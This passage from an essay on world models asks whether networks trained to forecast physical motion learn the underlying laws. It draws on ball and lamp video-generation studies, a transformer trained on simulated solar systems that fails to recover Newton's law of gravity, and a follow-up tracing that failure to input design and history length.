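The length of the history probably matters least. The lamp generators usually had two seconds of history and Kang's networks had three frames, but Kang's networks were nearly perfect within the training range, so three frames were enough for them to infer the speed. In the lamp study, the history mostly helped the generators find the lamp's current state.

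Pretraining is the most plausible explanation, but the evidence cannot separate its effect from that of an easier extrapolation task. Adapting a pretrained generator to the balls in Kang's experiments and testing it at speeds 10%, 50% and 100% beyond the training range would separate the two.

### Accurate orbits without a law of force

Good predictions can come from a model without the law even when the forecasts are almost perfect. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The question was whether it had gone from Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, to Newton, who explained them by a force between planet and sun,

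F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Their *inductive bias probe* tests how a model generalizes from a few examples of a new task. The researchers first specify the relevant state, which here is the planets' relative positions, relative velocities and masses. They make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state, train the model briefly on each, and compare its answers on new inputs. The model should give the same answer for sequences that end in the same state, and usually different answers for sequences that end in different states. The orbit model failed both tests.

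They then trained the model to output the force. After training on examples for 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. In a larger version of the experiment, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), with no dependence on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the predictions of a model that received the true state.

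That comparison somewhat favors the model with the true state. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so it may not be possible to infer the mass that the force formula requires from the positions. Not knowing the masses would cause errors in the size of the force that vary from planet to planet, but it doesn't explain why the distance dropped out.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the network first had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, which stopped errors from building up. They then varied how many earlier positions the network received.

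For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a Δt²,

where a is the acceleration caused by gravity. A network that receives only two positions cannot fit a curve through the past, so it has to work out a from the planet's distance to the sun. Probes recovered the force from such a network with an R² of 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for a network that received 100 positions. With 100 positions, the network encoded the size and orientation of the ellipse (0.998, against about 0.9 for two positions). The sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the force depended on position alone, which made this an easier problem than the one Vafa and colleagues set.

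The network with the longer history made better forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by noise. The longer history also removed the need to compute a force. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. They expect a model based on forces to predict better in conditions unlike its training data, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

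### Whether good forecasts with good confidence would be understanding

Suppose a model forecasts the 3D motion of objects from one image, and its probabilities are both sharp and calibrated. If this holds in every kind of scene, including scenes in which someone has changed a single cause, there is a strong case for calling it understanding. To predict correctly how likely a cup is to fall, for example, the model would have to respond to the cup's support, weight and surroundings as the world does. No experiment on the motion of objects could then distinguish it from a model that contains the laws. Requiring an explicit formula as well would be odd, since people can catch a ball without one, and some psychologists attribute people's intuitive physics to heuristics.

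The opposing argument is that nobody can test every kind of scene. Calibration depends on the cases tested, and a model can be very well calibrated on familiar cases for reasons unrelated to physical laws. The model that gave the ball a 50% chance of going right at every ridge was calibrated even though it ignored the tilt. Measuring sharpness would reveal that model's failure, but not that of the orbit transformer, whose forecasts were nearly perfect. Vafa and colleagues found that the transformer had not learned a law only when they gave it a task other than forecasting.

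The disagreement is about which cases the forecasts have to cover. A robot that handles cups in one kitchen needs good probabilities only in that kitchen, whether or not a law produced them. A claim that a model has learned mechanics requires good forecasts when causes are altered and when values fall well outside the training range. By that stricter standard, the evidence favours the sceptics for networks trained from scratch on simple scenes. The lamp results are a counterexample for pretrained generators, but they cover only one family of systems and modest extrapolations.

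A model that hasn't learned a physical law could still be reliable if its forecasts spread out for unfamiliar inputs, but tests of a single answer can't detect this. Kang and colleagues measured only the average error in speed, so their results don't show whether the generators' samples for an unfamiliar speed varied widely or agreed on the same wrong motion. Drawing a hundred videos from each starting clip would answer that question.
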